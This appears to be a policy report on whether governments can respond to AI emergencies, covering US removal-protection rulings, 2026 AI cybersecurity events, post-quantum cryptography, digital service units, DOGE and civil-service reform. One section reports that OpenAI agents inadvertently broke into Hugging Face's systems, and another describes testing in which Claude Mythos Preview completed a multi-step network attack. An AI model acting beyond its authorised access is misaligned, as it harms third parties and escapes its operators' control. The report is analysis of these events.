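On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress cannot protect FTC commissioners from dismissal without cause, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president. An agency uses executive power when it issues binding rules for private parties, judges cases against them or sues them. Presidents can therefore probably dismiss the leaders of dozens of agencies at will. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the dissenting justices named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Chemical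 Safety Board among the agencies affected. Those two are probably the closest existing models for a technical AI regulator.

The Court made one exception the same day, for the Fed. It ruled five to four in *Trump v. Cook* that Congress may protect the Fed's governors, because the Fed follows a tradition of independent banking that goes back to the first Congress. Talking Points Memo reports that Justice Barrett, who dissented, asked, "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?"

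Even the Fed's protection is uncertain. Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over an accusation of mortgage fraud that she denies. The Court said she was entitled to notice and a chance to respond, but it did not decide whether the accusation was sufficient cause (Congressional Research Service, *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*, 2026). In October 2026 the White House set up a committee to investigate her. Her lawyers called it "demonstrably biased" (Rugaber, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*, 2026), and in November she declined to appear (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). So far the Fed has continued to resist pressure on interest rates, raising them in September although Trump had repeatedly demanded cuts (Raw Story, *Trump forces hand-picked Fed chief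 into brawl*, 2026).

The Fed's independence is safest when it sets interest rates. The law firm Jones Day (2026) says it remains unclear how much other executive power the Fed may use while its governors are protected from removal. Vigna (2026), in *The Federal Reserve's not-quite-as-independent independence*, suggests that a president might use the Fed's role as a bank regulator against it. So if the Fed, or a body like it, were given authority over AI companies, it might not be able to use that authority independently.

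These rulings change little for CAISI, which already belongs to the Commerce Department, but they rule out the traditional design for an independent AI commission. A commission that could forbid the release of a model would be using executive power, and an AI regulator has no precedent from the 1790s to rely on. A body that only tested models and published the results might have a better claim to protection because it would not enforce anything against companies, but the Court left that question open. An American AI agency may therefore be unable to have both the power to stop a release and leaders protected from dismissal.

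The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also restrain a president by requiring a minimum number of members, or a large majority, before a commission can act. Suppose a five-member AI commission had three members from the president's party and needed four votes to approve a dangerous model. The president would then need at least one vote from the other party to get a model approved. But if the president dismissed both opposition members and left their seats empty, the commission could not approve any model. If emergency orders also needed four votes, it could not stop one either. Congress could preserve the commission's ability to stop a model by requiring only two votes to suspend one temporarily, while still requiring four to approve one, though a president could still dismiss members who voted to suspend.

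The Court did not address the job protections of ordinary civil servants below an agency's leaders, but the Congressional Research Service warns that the ruling may affect those too. If later decisions weaken them, a technical expert who reports that a favoured company's model is dangerous could be easier to fire, however well the agency pays.

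## Which public bodies have dealt with AI emergencies so far?

Three events in 2026 give direct evidence about who responds to an AI emergency. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds security flaws. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. An AI company had the first warning each time. Most of the response from public bodies came from established cybersecurity, financial and standards agencies, while AI institutes played a smaller role. All three events concern computer security, so they can't show who would respond to an engineered pandemic or a sudden loss of jobs.

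### Who responded to Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic learned from its own tests that Mythos could both find and exploit software flaws without human help. The company kept it from general release and first gave access to selected organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair flaws before attackers found them. No law required this, so whether the government was warned depended on the company's choice.

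Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and published its results within about a week. In three of ten attempts, the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that had no active defenders. This testing is the clearest contribution of a specialist AI body in 2026, because few other public offices could have checked Anthropic's account so quickly. But the institute could not repair any software or order anyone else to do so.

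Financial officials moved just as fast. In April the US Treasury secretary and the Fed's chairman called in the heads of large banks to discuss the model. They needed no new law or AI expertise, because they already supervised the banks and knew whom to call.

In June, the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) jointly warned company boards to make sure their defences would work in a real incident. They said the timeline for AI-powered attacks "is not years, it is months", as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*.

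Repair was the weak point, because someone has to write, test and install a fix for every flaw, and many hospitals and water utilities have few people who can do that. Better testing of AI models would not have reduced the number of repairs needed. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can order federal civilian agencies to install a fix, but it can only advise a private hospital. In late August, more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, were still warning that organisations such as hospitals and water utilities had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

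### The Hugging Face incident

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data online. The break-in added to fears about AI agents acting out of control, and some technology and government leaders renewed their calls for curbs on AI. OpenAI said in a report published on 26 August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

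OpenAI had the most direct authority over its own agents. American computer-crime law fits this case poorly because it gives investigators powers against people who break into systems on purpose, and nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in. After a plane crash, a federal safety board can collect the evidence and publish its own findings. Here, OpenAI published an account of its own agents' break-in at least three weeks later. Watney's proposed AI accident investigator would fill that gap, but faster hiring across government would not, because investigators would still need a legal right to examine a company's records.

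### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

Websites, banks and software makers rely on public-key cryptography to set up private connections and prove that a message or software update is genuine. The most common methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, use mathematical problems that are extremely hard to solve without a secret key.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Each company had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, and both had promptly told the US government. They did not disclose which algorithms were affected or how they had found the weaknesses. They said that the public faced no immediate threat, and that the weaknesses did not affect the new "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics.

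The companies have not published the dates of their discoveries. However, Anthropic stopped its AI cryptography research in October at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report based on two unnamed sources. The NSA therefore probably knew about the danger at least a month before it warned the public on 2 December.

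The NSA, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, sets cryptographic rules for classified and military systems. NSA (2026) told the owners of those systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA issued a calmer statement the same day with CISA and the White House cyber office, saying that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". CAISI did not sign the joint statement.

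The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets civilian cryptographic standards but can't compel private companies to adopt them. On 3 December, NIST (2026) urged organisations to speed up their transition to post-quantum cryptography, starting with the most critical systems. Google could apply more direct pressure. According to *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* (Johnson, 2026), Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting certificate authorities (the bodies that vouch for websites' identities) that used one common elliptic-curve algorithm.

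### A remedy designed for quantum computers

The agencies could recommend a replacement at once because NIST had spent years preparing one for a different threat, quantum computers. Mathematicians have known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. In December 2016 NIST invited cryptographers worldwide to submit alternatives. It accepted 69 designs into the first round and published them so other researchers could try to break them.

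Many designs failed, including SIKE, which had survived into the fourth round when two researchers broke it in 2022, in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary computer. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024, seven years and eight months after it opened the competition. If it had started in October 2026 and worked at the same speed, it would not have finished them until mid-2034. An emergency might have shortened the process, but SIKE's late failure shows why skipping years of public testing would have been dangerous.

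A rule proposed by the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows what the early start was worth. Let x be the number of years that information must stay secret, y the years needed to finish switching to new cryptography, and z the years until someone can break the old kind. Some secrets will come out too early if:

x + y > z

Suppose medical records must stay secret for ten years, the switch to a new encryption method takes four, and an attack on the old method becomes possible in twelve. Records encrypted with the old method in the last two years of the switch will come out too early. If AI brings the attack forward to year six, every record encrypted with the old method during the switch will come out too early. So will some that hospitals have already sent, because, as the NSA warned, adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt later. A government can do little to delay the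 attack, but NIST had already shortened the switch by nearly eight years before anyone knew that AI might bring the attack forward.

Other parts of government had built on NIST's work before the discoveries became public. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting deadlines for federal agencies, and in September the NSA announced further measures under such an order, citing the threat from quantum computers (NSA, 2026). The NSA already had a list of approved algorithms with a deadline of 1 January 2027 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The December warning could therefore speed up an existing programme.

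Britain benefited from the same preparation. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The agency's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, said post-quantum encryption already protected about 70% of British internet traffic (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). People who used reputable online services and automatic updates would get the new protection without doing anything. The NCSC kept its existing target of moving the highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, but Whitehouse stressed that the target was not optional.

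### What was missing in December?

The US government's public explanation was poor. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published separate research on lattices, the mathematics behind most of the new standards, and many people could not tell whether the warning referred to it. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that the conflicting messages caused confusion, and *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) says they unsettled financial markets.

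In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, independent security expert Soghoian (2026) criticises NIST for posting only one statement, late on 3 December, which named no algorithms and didn't seem to address the private disclosures. People had to rely on hints from company executives and former officials, several of which pointed to a widely used family of elliptic curves, but the government did not confirm this. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to a rushed upgrade, like Y2K but without the years of planning, which could take important systems offline.

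Naming the algorithm would have told attackers where to look, but Whitehouse showed that officials could reveal more without naming it. In a briefing on 3 December he confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's published research, and told people not to worry about their bank accounts. His information came second-hand from the Americans, so the difference was more in communication than in technical knowledge.

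Trust was another problem because the NSA also gathers intelligence by breaking codes, so it can benefit from weaknesses that others leave unrepaired. Soghoian wants NIST to speak for the government instead, and wants outside cryptographers to receive briefings and be free to discuss them. He also argues that many people who make cybersecurity policy lack the background to evaluate it, a gap that ordinary technical hiring could narrow.

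It is also unclear who has authority over the research itself. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography work at the NSA's request. The agency is now considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and let it see important findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to make such decisions. Soghoian replied that foreign companies would do the research instead.

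Clearances would also exclude many foreign experts, a problem Watney had already identified in classified discussions of AI. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a similar pause in defensive research could erase about two-thirds of the American lead.

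### What does the cryptography case show about general capacity?

NIST's replacement standards are the best evidence so far that technical capacity outside AI policy can help in an AI emergency. To produce them, NIST needed mathematicians, patience and a process that outsiders trusted. Nobody there had to predict in 2016 that AI would find these weaknesses. An AI institute could have discovered the weaknesses earlier by testing models, but it could not have produced replacement standards in a few weeks.

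The switch also depends heavily on ordinary administration. The NSA instructs organisations to list every system that uses vulnerable cryptography, write the new requirements into purchasing contracts, and replace equipment they cannot update. An agency with no reliable inventory of its computers will struggle with the first step, and slow purchasing rules will hold up the other two. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. The executive order gives federal agencies until 2030 to protect secret keys in their most important systems, until 2031 for digital signatures in those systems, and until 2035 for everything else. Government systems are older and more varied, and agencies may finish early, but those deadlines allow a very slow switch.

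However, NIST's competition was itself the work of specialists, though in cryptography rather than AI. A funder could pay for a similar programme without changing civil-service law or general purchasing rules. The case therefore supports broad reform mainly for the later stage, when thousands of offices have to install what the specialists designed.

The timing was also lucky. In July, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that AI could hardly have become good at breaking codes at a better time, because the world was already changing its algorithms (quoted in Willison 2026). If AI had reached this level in 2018, there would have been no tested replacement. The weaknesses also happened to be in the older cryptography. Similar models may find flaws in the newer cryptography too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already described a serious attack on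 HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that was not yet in use. Anthropic said its November research on lattices had no practical consequences but lowered its long-term confidence in some lattices. NIST remains confident in its standards, one of which does not use lattices.

The safest lesson may be to make algorithms easier to replace, which security experts call cryptographic agility. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) recommends it because cryptography is developing faster than people are used to. Agility keeps options open, since an organisation that can change algorithms quickly doesn't need to guess which one will fail next.

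Like the thalidomide case, this one attracts attention because it has gone well so far, so we cannot infer from it how often such preparation succeeds. No government can serve as a comparison, because NIST published its standards for everyone, much as American repairs before Y2K may have protected Italy. The outcome is also still uncertain, since most of the deadlines are years away.

### Do digitally advanced governments have fewer AI incidents?

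Evidence from many governments would help with the first of these problems. *The Chancellor Trap*, a paper from February 2026, finds that digitally advanced administrations are less likely to have AI incidents on public record. If this means that their AI systems fail less often, it is a direct argument for improving government technology in general. But the statistical support is weak, and public records are a poor measure of failure:

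recorded incidents = AI systems in use × failures per system × share of failures that become public

A digitally advanced administration might have fewer public incidents because better staff and testing reduce the number of failures per system, or because it corrects mistakes before outsiders notice or hides them better. Suppose one government has 100 failures, of which 10% become public, and another has 40, of which half become public. The first has 10 public incidents and the second has 20, so the first looks safer despite having more than twice as many failures. Auditors with access to internal fault records could tell which government has fewer failures.

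## What did digital service units achieve, and why were some undone so easily?

A digital service unit is an in-house government team of engineers, designers and product managers that builds or repairs public services. Several governments have used these units to improve their technology in general, and auditors in Britain and the United States have examined the results. In early 2025, the two best-known American units ceased to exist in their original form within six weeks of each other.

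### From GOV.UK to HealthCare.gov

Britain set up the Government Digital Service (GDS) in 2011 inside the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government. GDS built GOV.UK, a single site that replaced most departments' websites, and in 2012 it chose 25 public services to redesign from beginning to end.

American officials began discussing a similar team in January 2013, according to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of 18F* (2016). That October the government opened HealthCare.gov, a website where people could buy private health insurance under the Affordable Care Act, but many could not use it. Different companies had built its parts, which often failed to work together. Nobody had installed software to monitor the whole system, so staff struggled to find what was breaking.

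A small group of engineers and product managers from private companies then worked alongside the officials and contractors for about three months. They recommended monitoring software, and the contractors' technical staff met in one place to solve problems. By March 2014 the site was stable. The U.S. Digital Service's *Report to Congress* (2016) credits the rescue with helping eight million people sign up, although its timeline shows that only 5.3 million of them did so through HealthCare.gov. The U.S. Digital Service grew out of the rescue and had reason to praise it, but the site's recovery is not in doubt.

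Two permanent units followed in 2014. 18F, named after its address at 18th and F Streets in Washington, opened in March at the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles federal buildings and purchasing. The White House created the US Digital Service in August and chose an engineer from the rescue team to lead it.

### The power to refuse and the need to sell

Governments have traditionally bought software by writing a long list of requirements, hiring a contractor for several years and finding out at the end whether the product works. A digital service team instead studies the people who will use a service, releases a simple version early and keeps changing it. The US Digital Service helped the immigration agency restart a failed project in this way, and the agency began releasing improvements every week instead of every quarter. But after two years, the agency was processing only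 25% of applications electronically.

Although the three units used similar methods, they had very different power over the rest of government.

| Unit | Home | Money | Power over other agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | Cabinet Office | Central budget (£455 million for 2016–20) | Could block digital spending above £100,000 |
| 18F | General Services Administration | Fees from client agencies | None; it worked by invitation |
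| US Digital Service | White House budget office | Money from Congress ($14 million in 2016) | White House backing, sometimes without an invitation |

A British department that ignored GDS's standards could lose permission to spend. This gave GDS influence, but its spending checks were badly targeted. The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2017) found that requests for up to £1 million took 47% of the time GDS staff spent on spending controls and produced 1% of the savings. GDS could have stopped checking those requests and kept almost all the savings, though it would have lost a way to enforce its standards on small projects.

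18F had to persuade agencies to hire it. It paid its staff from a GSA fund and was supposed to repay the money by charging clients by the hour. GSA chose this arrangement partly so that the team would survive changes of administration. But in the 2015 budget year 18F spent $31.76 million and earned $22.26 million. To break even on the same hours, it would have had to charge about 43% more, at a time when it was keeping prices low to attract clients. By June 2016 its losses had reached $31.66 million. The GSA Office of Inspector General blamed over-optimistic forecasts, rapid hiring and staff time spent on work no client was paying for.

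Eaves and 18F co-founder Hartley (2025) take a kinder view of that unpaid time in *Learning From the Legacy of 18F*. They describe how staff noticed several agencies struggling with the same problem and built a shared tool for it. For example, security, privacy and accessibility rules could push the cost of even a one-page federal website to $3–5 million, so 18F built a platform that already met them and cut the cost to almost nothing. 18F could record a loss on such work even when the rest of government gained from it.

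Eaves and Hartley also concede that the need to sell its services sometimes kept 18F from working on the most critical problems. That would be a serious weakness in an AI emergency, because an agency that doesn't know its systems are vulnerable is unlikely to pay someone to repair them.

### How much did the units save?

Government Digital Service's *How digital and technology transformation saved £1.7bn last year* (2015) put the savings from digital work across the British government at £1.7 billion for 2014–15, and attributed about £600 million of this to GDS's own work. Spending controls accounted for £391 million of the £600 million, while redesigned services added only £7.3 million that GDS hadn't counted elsewhere. On these figures, GDS saved far more by questioning other people's projects than by improving services.

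Savings from spending controls are hard to verify because someone has to estimate what a department would otherwise have spent. If a department asks for £10 million because it expects GDS to cut the request to £7 million, the recorded £3 million saving isn't real. Computer Weekly's *NAO criticises GDS IT savings method* reported that auditors had criticised how GDS calculated its savings for 2013–14. Ministers later gave Parliament figures, which they described as audited, of £91 million for 2013–14 and £391 million for the next year (Parallel Parliament).

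The redesigned services had mixed results too. GDS had enough data to assess 22 of the 25, and found the benefits exceeded the costs in only 12. In nearly two-thirds of the projects, the new web pages did not lead departments to change or streamline the older systems behind them. New Jersey's unemployment office had a similar problem in 2020, when a better form could not remove the rules that sent claims to its staff. GOV.UK Verify, a shared way to prove identity online, also disappointed. Some people found it difficult to use, and by 2017 nine of the 12 services that had adopted it offered another way to log in.

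American evidence from the early years is thinner. *Digital Service Programs* (2016), by Congress's auditor, GAO, surveyed the officials who had worked with each unit. Of the 26 who answered about 18F, 23 were satisfied, as were all nine who answered about the US Digital Service. But their satisfaction doesn't prove that the public benefited, and the US Digital Service had measured progress on only one of its goals. The White House budget office told GAO in 2022 and again in 2024 that it would do nothing more about this gap in measurement.

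According to the U.S. Digital Service, its new online form for veterans' healthcare raised online applications from 62 a day to more than 500. The service also helped the Pentagon pay outside hackers to report security flaws in its websites. They found 138 flaws for $150,000, while the Pentagon estimated that a similar audit by a contractor would have cost $1 million. A government would need similar skills to respond to AI-enabled cyberattacks, but on a much larger scale, since Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws.

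Former 18F employees make larger claims. Waldo Jaquith, quoted in Moynihan's *Requiem for 18F*, says he was on a team of four that saved the Defense Department $500 million in three days. This may be true, since stopping one bad contract can save a great deal, but it is one participant's recollection, and the amount saved again depends on what the department would otherwise have spent.

### Direct File

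Direct File, the free tax filing service that Pahlka named as a reason for hope, was a joint project of the IRS, 18F, the US Digital Service and contractors. *Interrupted projects*, a web page by former 18F staff, reports that more than 140,000 taxpayers in 12 states used the pilot in 2024 and saved an estimated $5.6 million in preparation fees. That is about $40 each, before subtracting what the government spent to build and run the service.

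In 2025 the government offered Direct File in 25 states, and about 300,000 people used it, double the number a year earlier. That was a tiny share of American taxpayers, but the growth suggests that the team could expand a service even when the rules are complicated and mistakes are costly. The administration cancelled Direct File that autumn.

### Why did the American units fall?

On his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, President Trump renamed the US Digital Service the US DOGE Service and made it the base for DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting effort. He could do this by executive order because the service already had an office in the White House, a budget and staff. On 14 February an anonymous DOGE email dismissed about a third of the staff. Later that month another 21 resigned, saying they would not use their skills to "dismantle critical public services" (Goldman 2025, *Elon Musk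 overhauled the Obama-era Digital Services agency*).

GSA abolished 18F overnight on 1 March. About 85 people lost their jobs, according to an employee quoted in Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office*. Thomas Shedd, the GSA official who announced the closure, wrote that the administration had told the agency to cut "non-essential consulting".

A GSA spokesperson gave a fuller case in The Intercept's *Musk Is Firing Federal Workers Who Prevent Bloated Tech Contracts* (2025), saying that 18F had missed its cost-recovery target every year, most recently by $18 million, and charged more than private companies would have for the same work. A former employee replied that GSA had set the target to pay for work well beyond 18F's own, and that large consulting firms would have cost taxpayers more.

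18F had also made mistakes that its opponents could point to. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA OIG Issues New Report on 18F’s Noncompliance* (2017) concluded that the team had routinely ignored basic security rules. In 2023 the same office found that officials had misled agencies by claiming that Login.gov, a sign-in service that began at 18F, met an identity-checking standard when it did not.

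Critics of 18F's closure doubt that saving money was the main reason. Moynihan points out that right-wing media had attacked its inclusive workplace culture shortly before Musk announced on X that the unit had been "deleted". Former employees told The Intercept that they would have objected to wasteful contracts that benefited Musk or other allies of the president. Their comments raise a suspicion about motive but are not evidence of any particular contract.

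18F had been in financial trouble since its first year. That could have justified new prices, a different source of funding or an orderly closure, but it does not explain why GSA gave the teams no time to hand over their work. The teams left behind an unfinished website for the National Weather Service and an early attempt to replace the unreliable system that holds records on unaccompanied migrant children. 18F had also been working to speed up construction permits, one of the administration's own priorities. *Interrupted projects* describes how an executive order later cited this work and the government had to form a new team to continue it.

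### DOGE's savings

Trump ordered DOGE to make government more efficient by modernising its technology and software, which sounds much like the old unit's purpose. In practice it focused on cancelling contracts and grants and cutting the federal workforce. It claimed to have saved $215 billion, far short of the $2 trillion once promised.

GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) examined the $110 billion of that total that DOGE attributed to contracts, grants and leases. DOGE had not published enough information to check how it had calculated 96% of the grant savings. Only 43% of the claimed contract savings came from contracts that agencies had ended completely or in part. DOGE listed $1.7 billion in savings from a contract for computer support at military hospitals and clinics, although it had agreed to leave the contract alone after the Pentagon explained what it was for.

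DOGE often treated a contract's maximum value as if the government were certain to spend it. It claimed $4 billion in savings from an Air Force technology contract after officials lowered the maximum by $3.75 billion, but officials can raise the maximum again if the Air Force needs the work. When GAO examined 21 contracts, it could identify only $77.8 million that agencies had freed for other uses. Agencies also sometimes paid for the same work in another way. The Department of Homeland Security said it had avoided $10.5 billion in costs by cancelling contracts, then spent $1.7 billion in 2025 on other contracts to meet the same needs, according to FedScoop's *DOGE, DHS axed IT contracts to save money* (2026).

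The administration maintains that DOGE did useful work. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told Congress that it had "made some really important strides" (Bogardus and Waldman (2026), *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th*). The Partnership for Public Service, a group that promotes better government, estimates that DOGE and related cuts cost the economy more than $165 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). This estimate includes benefits that cancelled grants were expected to produce, so one cannot simply subtract it from DOGE's claimed savings. Both figures depend heavily on assumptions about what would have happened otherwise.

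### Access to government data

Trump also ordered agencies to give DOGE full and prompt access to their unclassified records and computer systems. At the Treasury, one DOGE employee could view and copy data in three of the systems that send out federal payments. Officials also mistakenly gave that person the ability to change data in one system, although auditors found no sign of any changes. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026) reports that the employee sent payment information to another agency without encrypting it or getting approval. The Treasury bureau responsible had fully implemented only five of the 14 security controls the auditors checked.

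The Social Security Administration had more serious problems. A federal judge restricted DOGE's access to its data in March 2025, and the Supreme Court lifted the restriction that June. In January 2026 the government corrected its earlier testimony, according to Michigan Public's *The Trump administration admits even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data* (2026). It admitted that DOGE staff had shared data through an unapproved outside server, and that the agency could not tell what they had shared. One DOGE employee had also signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to use voter rolls to overturn election results, though the agency had seen no evidence that the group received any data.

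A team responding to an AI emergency might well need broad access to government systems too, because it would have to inspect computers before it could repair them. But combining so much personal data is itself dangerous. The Treasury case suggests some fairly easy precautions, such as automatically blocking unencrypted files and making staff accept the security rules before they receive a laptop.

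### The loss of technical staff

By November 2025 the government's personnel director was saying DOGE no longer existed as a centralised body, and its temporary organisation formally ended on 4 July 2026. The permanent US DOGE Service continues, and its acting head said in June it was largely carrying on the mission of the US Digital Service. Other DOGE staff moved to the National Design Studio, a new White House team that redesigns government websites. The administration therefore still wants a digital service unit, but has had to rebuild part of the capacity it dismantled.

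The wider loss of staff will be harder to reverse. Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026) counts 19,519 technology and data employees who left the federal government between 20 January and the end of 2025. New hires reduced the net loss to 17,228. Only about 450 people were laid off. Most retired, resigned or accepted an offer to leave with several months' pay, though many who left dispute that they did so voluntarily. The whole workforce across 22 large agencies shrank by more than 11%, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026).

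The departures have already slowed work on IRS tax systems and stalled an overhaul of a system that tracks diseases such as tuberculosis. Greg Barbaccia, the government's chief information officer, replied that disruption isn't always bad and that he had seen no major system failures. That was a reasonable point in January 2026, but ordinary operations are a weak test of whether an agency has enough engineers for an emergency.

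The administration is hiring again, including through US Tech Force, a programme for 1,000 early-career technologists. If the programme fills every place, it will replace about 6% of the net loss, mostly with people who don't yet know the old systems. Cowen had argued that laying off federal staff should come early in preparing for advanced AI. The 2025 cuts did much of what he proposed, but they also removed many of the people who could have tested AI tools and connected them to government systems.

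### Could a different design have lasted?

Congress had not established either American unit in law, so the president and GSA could rename or close them without its approval. A law would have made this slower and easier to challenge in court, but it would not have guaranteed their survival. The administration dismantled the foreign aid agency USAID even though Congress had established it in law.

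DOGE also relied on presidential support, which limited what it could achieve. Wayne Crews of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, told Bogardus and Waldman that laws, civil-service rules and established interests protect much of the bureaucracy. He concluded that lasting reform has to change those institutions. A team that depends on the president can repair a website or cancel a contract within weeks, but it has much less power to change the rules that caused the website's problems.

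Eaves and Hartley recommend spreading technologists across agencies. Suppose a government employs 100 engineers in one central unit, which has a 10% chance of closing each year. The chance that it closes within five years is 41%. If the same engineers work in ten agencies, and each team independently faces the same 10% risk, the chance of losing all ten teams within five years is about one in 7,500. But the risks in 2025 were not independent, because one president ordered cuts everywhere, and 18 of the 22 agencies that GAO examined lost more than a tenth of their staff. Spreading engineers across agencies therefore protects them better against a hostile department head than against a hostile president.

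Britain's unit has lasted longer, although it too depends on ministers' support. In January 2025 the government merged GDS with other central technology teams, including one that builds AI tools for civil servants, and placed it in the science and technology department, which also houses the AI Security Institute. GDS had had failures by then, including Verify, which the government closed in 2023. Ministers responded by reorganising the unit and replacing its products, but they kept a central team of technologists throughout.

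American states' digital teams offer some protection against federal cuts because a president cannot close them. Vinton, Overmann and Barofsky (2026), in *Introducing Digital Service Retros*, report that state and local governments have made "landmark investments" in digital teams, which have produced results and savings. They support such teams and give no figures, so it is hard to tell how much of the federal loss the states have made up. 18F had helped Maryland set up a digital team for its new family leave insurance programme. When 18F closed, Maryland lost 18F's help with the programme's website but kept its own team. State teams can repair benefit systems before a surge in unemployment, but they cannot change the federal rules behind them, as New Jersey found.

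## Can civil-service reform pay off before transformative AI arrives?

Digital teams have to work with the staff that personnel rules allow agencies to hire and keep. Civil-service reform changes those rules across government. To count as AI readiness, it has to improve what government can do before transformative AI arrives. Some of the best American evidence on whether reform improves government, and how quickly, comes from the Pendleton Act of 1883.

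### The Pendleton Act in post offices and customs houses

For much of the nineteenth century, American politicians gave federal jobs to supporters, who campaigned for them and handed over part of their pay. In 1881 a disappointed job-seeker assassinated President Garfield, and two years later Congress passed the Pendleton Act. It introduced competitive exams for some federal jobs, protected the people in those jobs from political dismissal and banned the forced contributions.

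Aneja and Xu (2023), in *Strengthening State Capacity*, studied the effect on the Post Office, which then employed about a third of federal workers. The law first covered post offices with at least 50 staff, in 23 large cities, and in 1893 a presidential order added 556 more. Because the reform arrived in stages, Aneja and Xu could compare how delivery errors changed in reformed cities and in cities that were still waiting. In simplified form, they estimated:

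log(errors) = β × (reformed city × after reform) + city effect + year effect + controls

The city effect removes lasting differences between cities, and the year effect removes changes that affected all cities equally. β is then roughly the proportional change in errors due to the reform. Railway mail clerks, who belonged to a different branch of the service, recorded the errors, so a post office could not hide its own mistakes.

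Errors fell by 15–20%, and in cities with more detailed records, each carrier handled 8–10% more mail. Larger offices got the reform first, which could have distorted the comparison, but an improvement of about 15% remained after Aneja and Xu controlled for office size. They found a similar pattern after both the 1883 and 1893 expansions, which makes a coincidence less likely.

The exams probably contributed little to the gains. Five years after the reform, half the staff of the average reformed office were still patronage appointees, and the new recruits looked much like the old ones. The gains were largest in election years, when politicians would otherwise have replaced experienced clerks. In the American Economic Association's *Building better bureaucracy* (2024), Xu said that lower turnover seemed to be the main cause, which is a problem for reformers who want to make officials easier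 to dismiss.

*Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (Moreira and Pérez, 2021) found a more disappointing result in the Customs Service, which collected over half of federal revenue. Only customs districts with 50 or more employees had to use exams. New hires in the posts that required an exam were 11 percentage points less likely to have come from unskilled work and 9 points more likely to have come from a profession. Turnover over two years was 27% lower in the reformed districts. Yet even over 20 years, those districts collected no more revenue per dollar spent.

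One reason is that the law exempted low-paid posts and the head of each district. Districts responded by hiring more people into the exempt posts, whose share of the staff nearly doubled. Moreira and Pérez think this incomplete coverage was central to the disappointing result. In the post offices, by contrast, the law covered every clerk and carrier.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Only 11 customs districts had to adopt exams, so the customs estimate is imprecise, and Aneja and Xu note that their own result falls within its margin of error. Customs revenue also depends on how much merchants import, so it reflects staff performance less directly than misrouted letters do. Together, the studies suggest that civil-service reform can work, but that a partial version may improve the staff without improving the service. Both studies concern routine work, however, so neither shows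 how a reformed office would handle an emergency.

How long civil-service reform takes to pay off depends on when one starts counting. Inside a reformed post office, errors fell after the change, and the improvement grew for some years before levelling off. Extending the reform to the rest of government took much longer. The 1883 law covered about 10% of federal employees at first and 80% by 1921. Support for reform had been growing since the Civil War ended in 1865. A donor who backed the cause that year would have waited 18 years just for the law to pass, while one who started after Garfield's death in 1881 would have waited about two.

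### What is a good official worth?

Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, used data on 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies to estimate how much competence affects the prices they pay. They used the text of contracts to group purchases of nearly identical goods, then compared what different buyers paid. Many organisations worked with several procurement officers over time, and many officers worked with several organisations, so the researchers could see what happened when a school or hospital changed its officer. Prices fell sharply when a more effective officer took over.

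Officials and their organisations together explained 39% of the variation in prices, about half each. If the worst quarter of buyers had performed as well as a buyer at the 75th percentile, the government would have spent about 12% less, saving some $10 billion a year.

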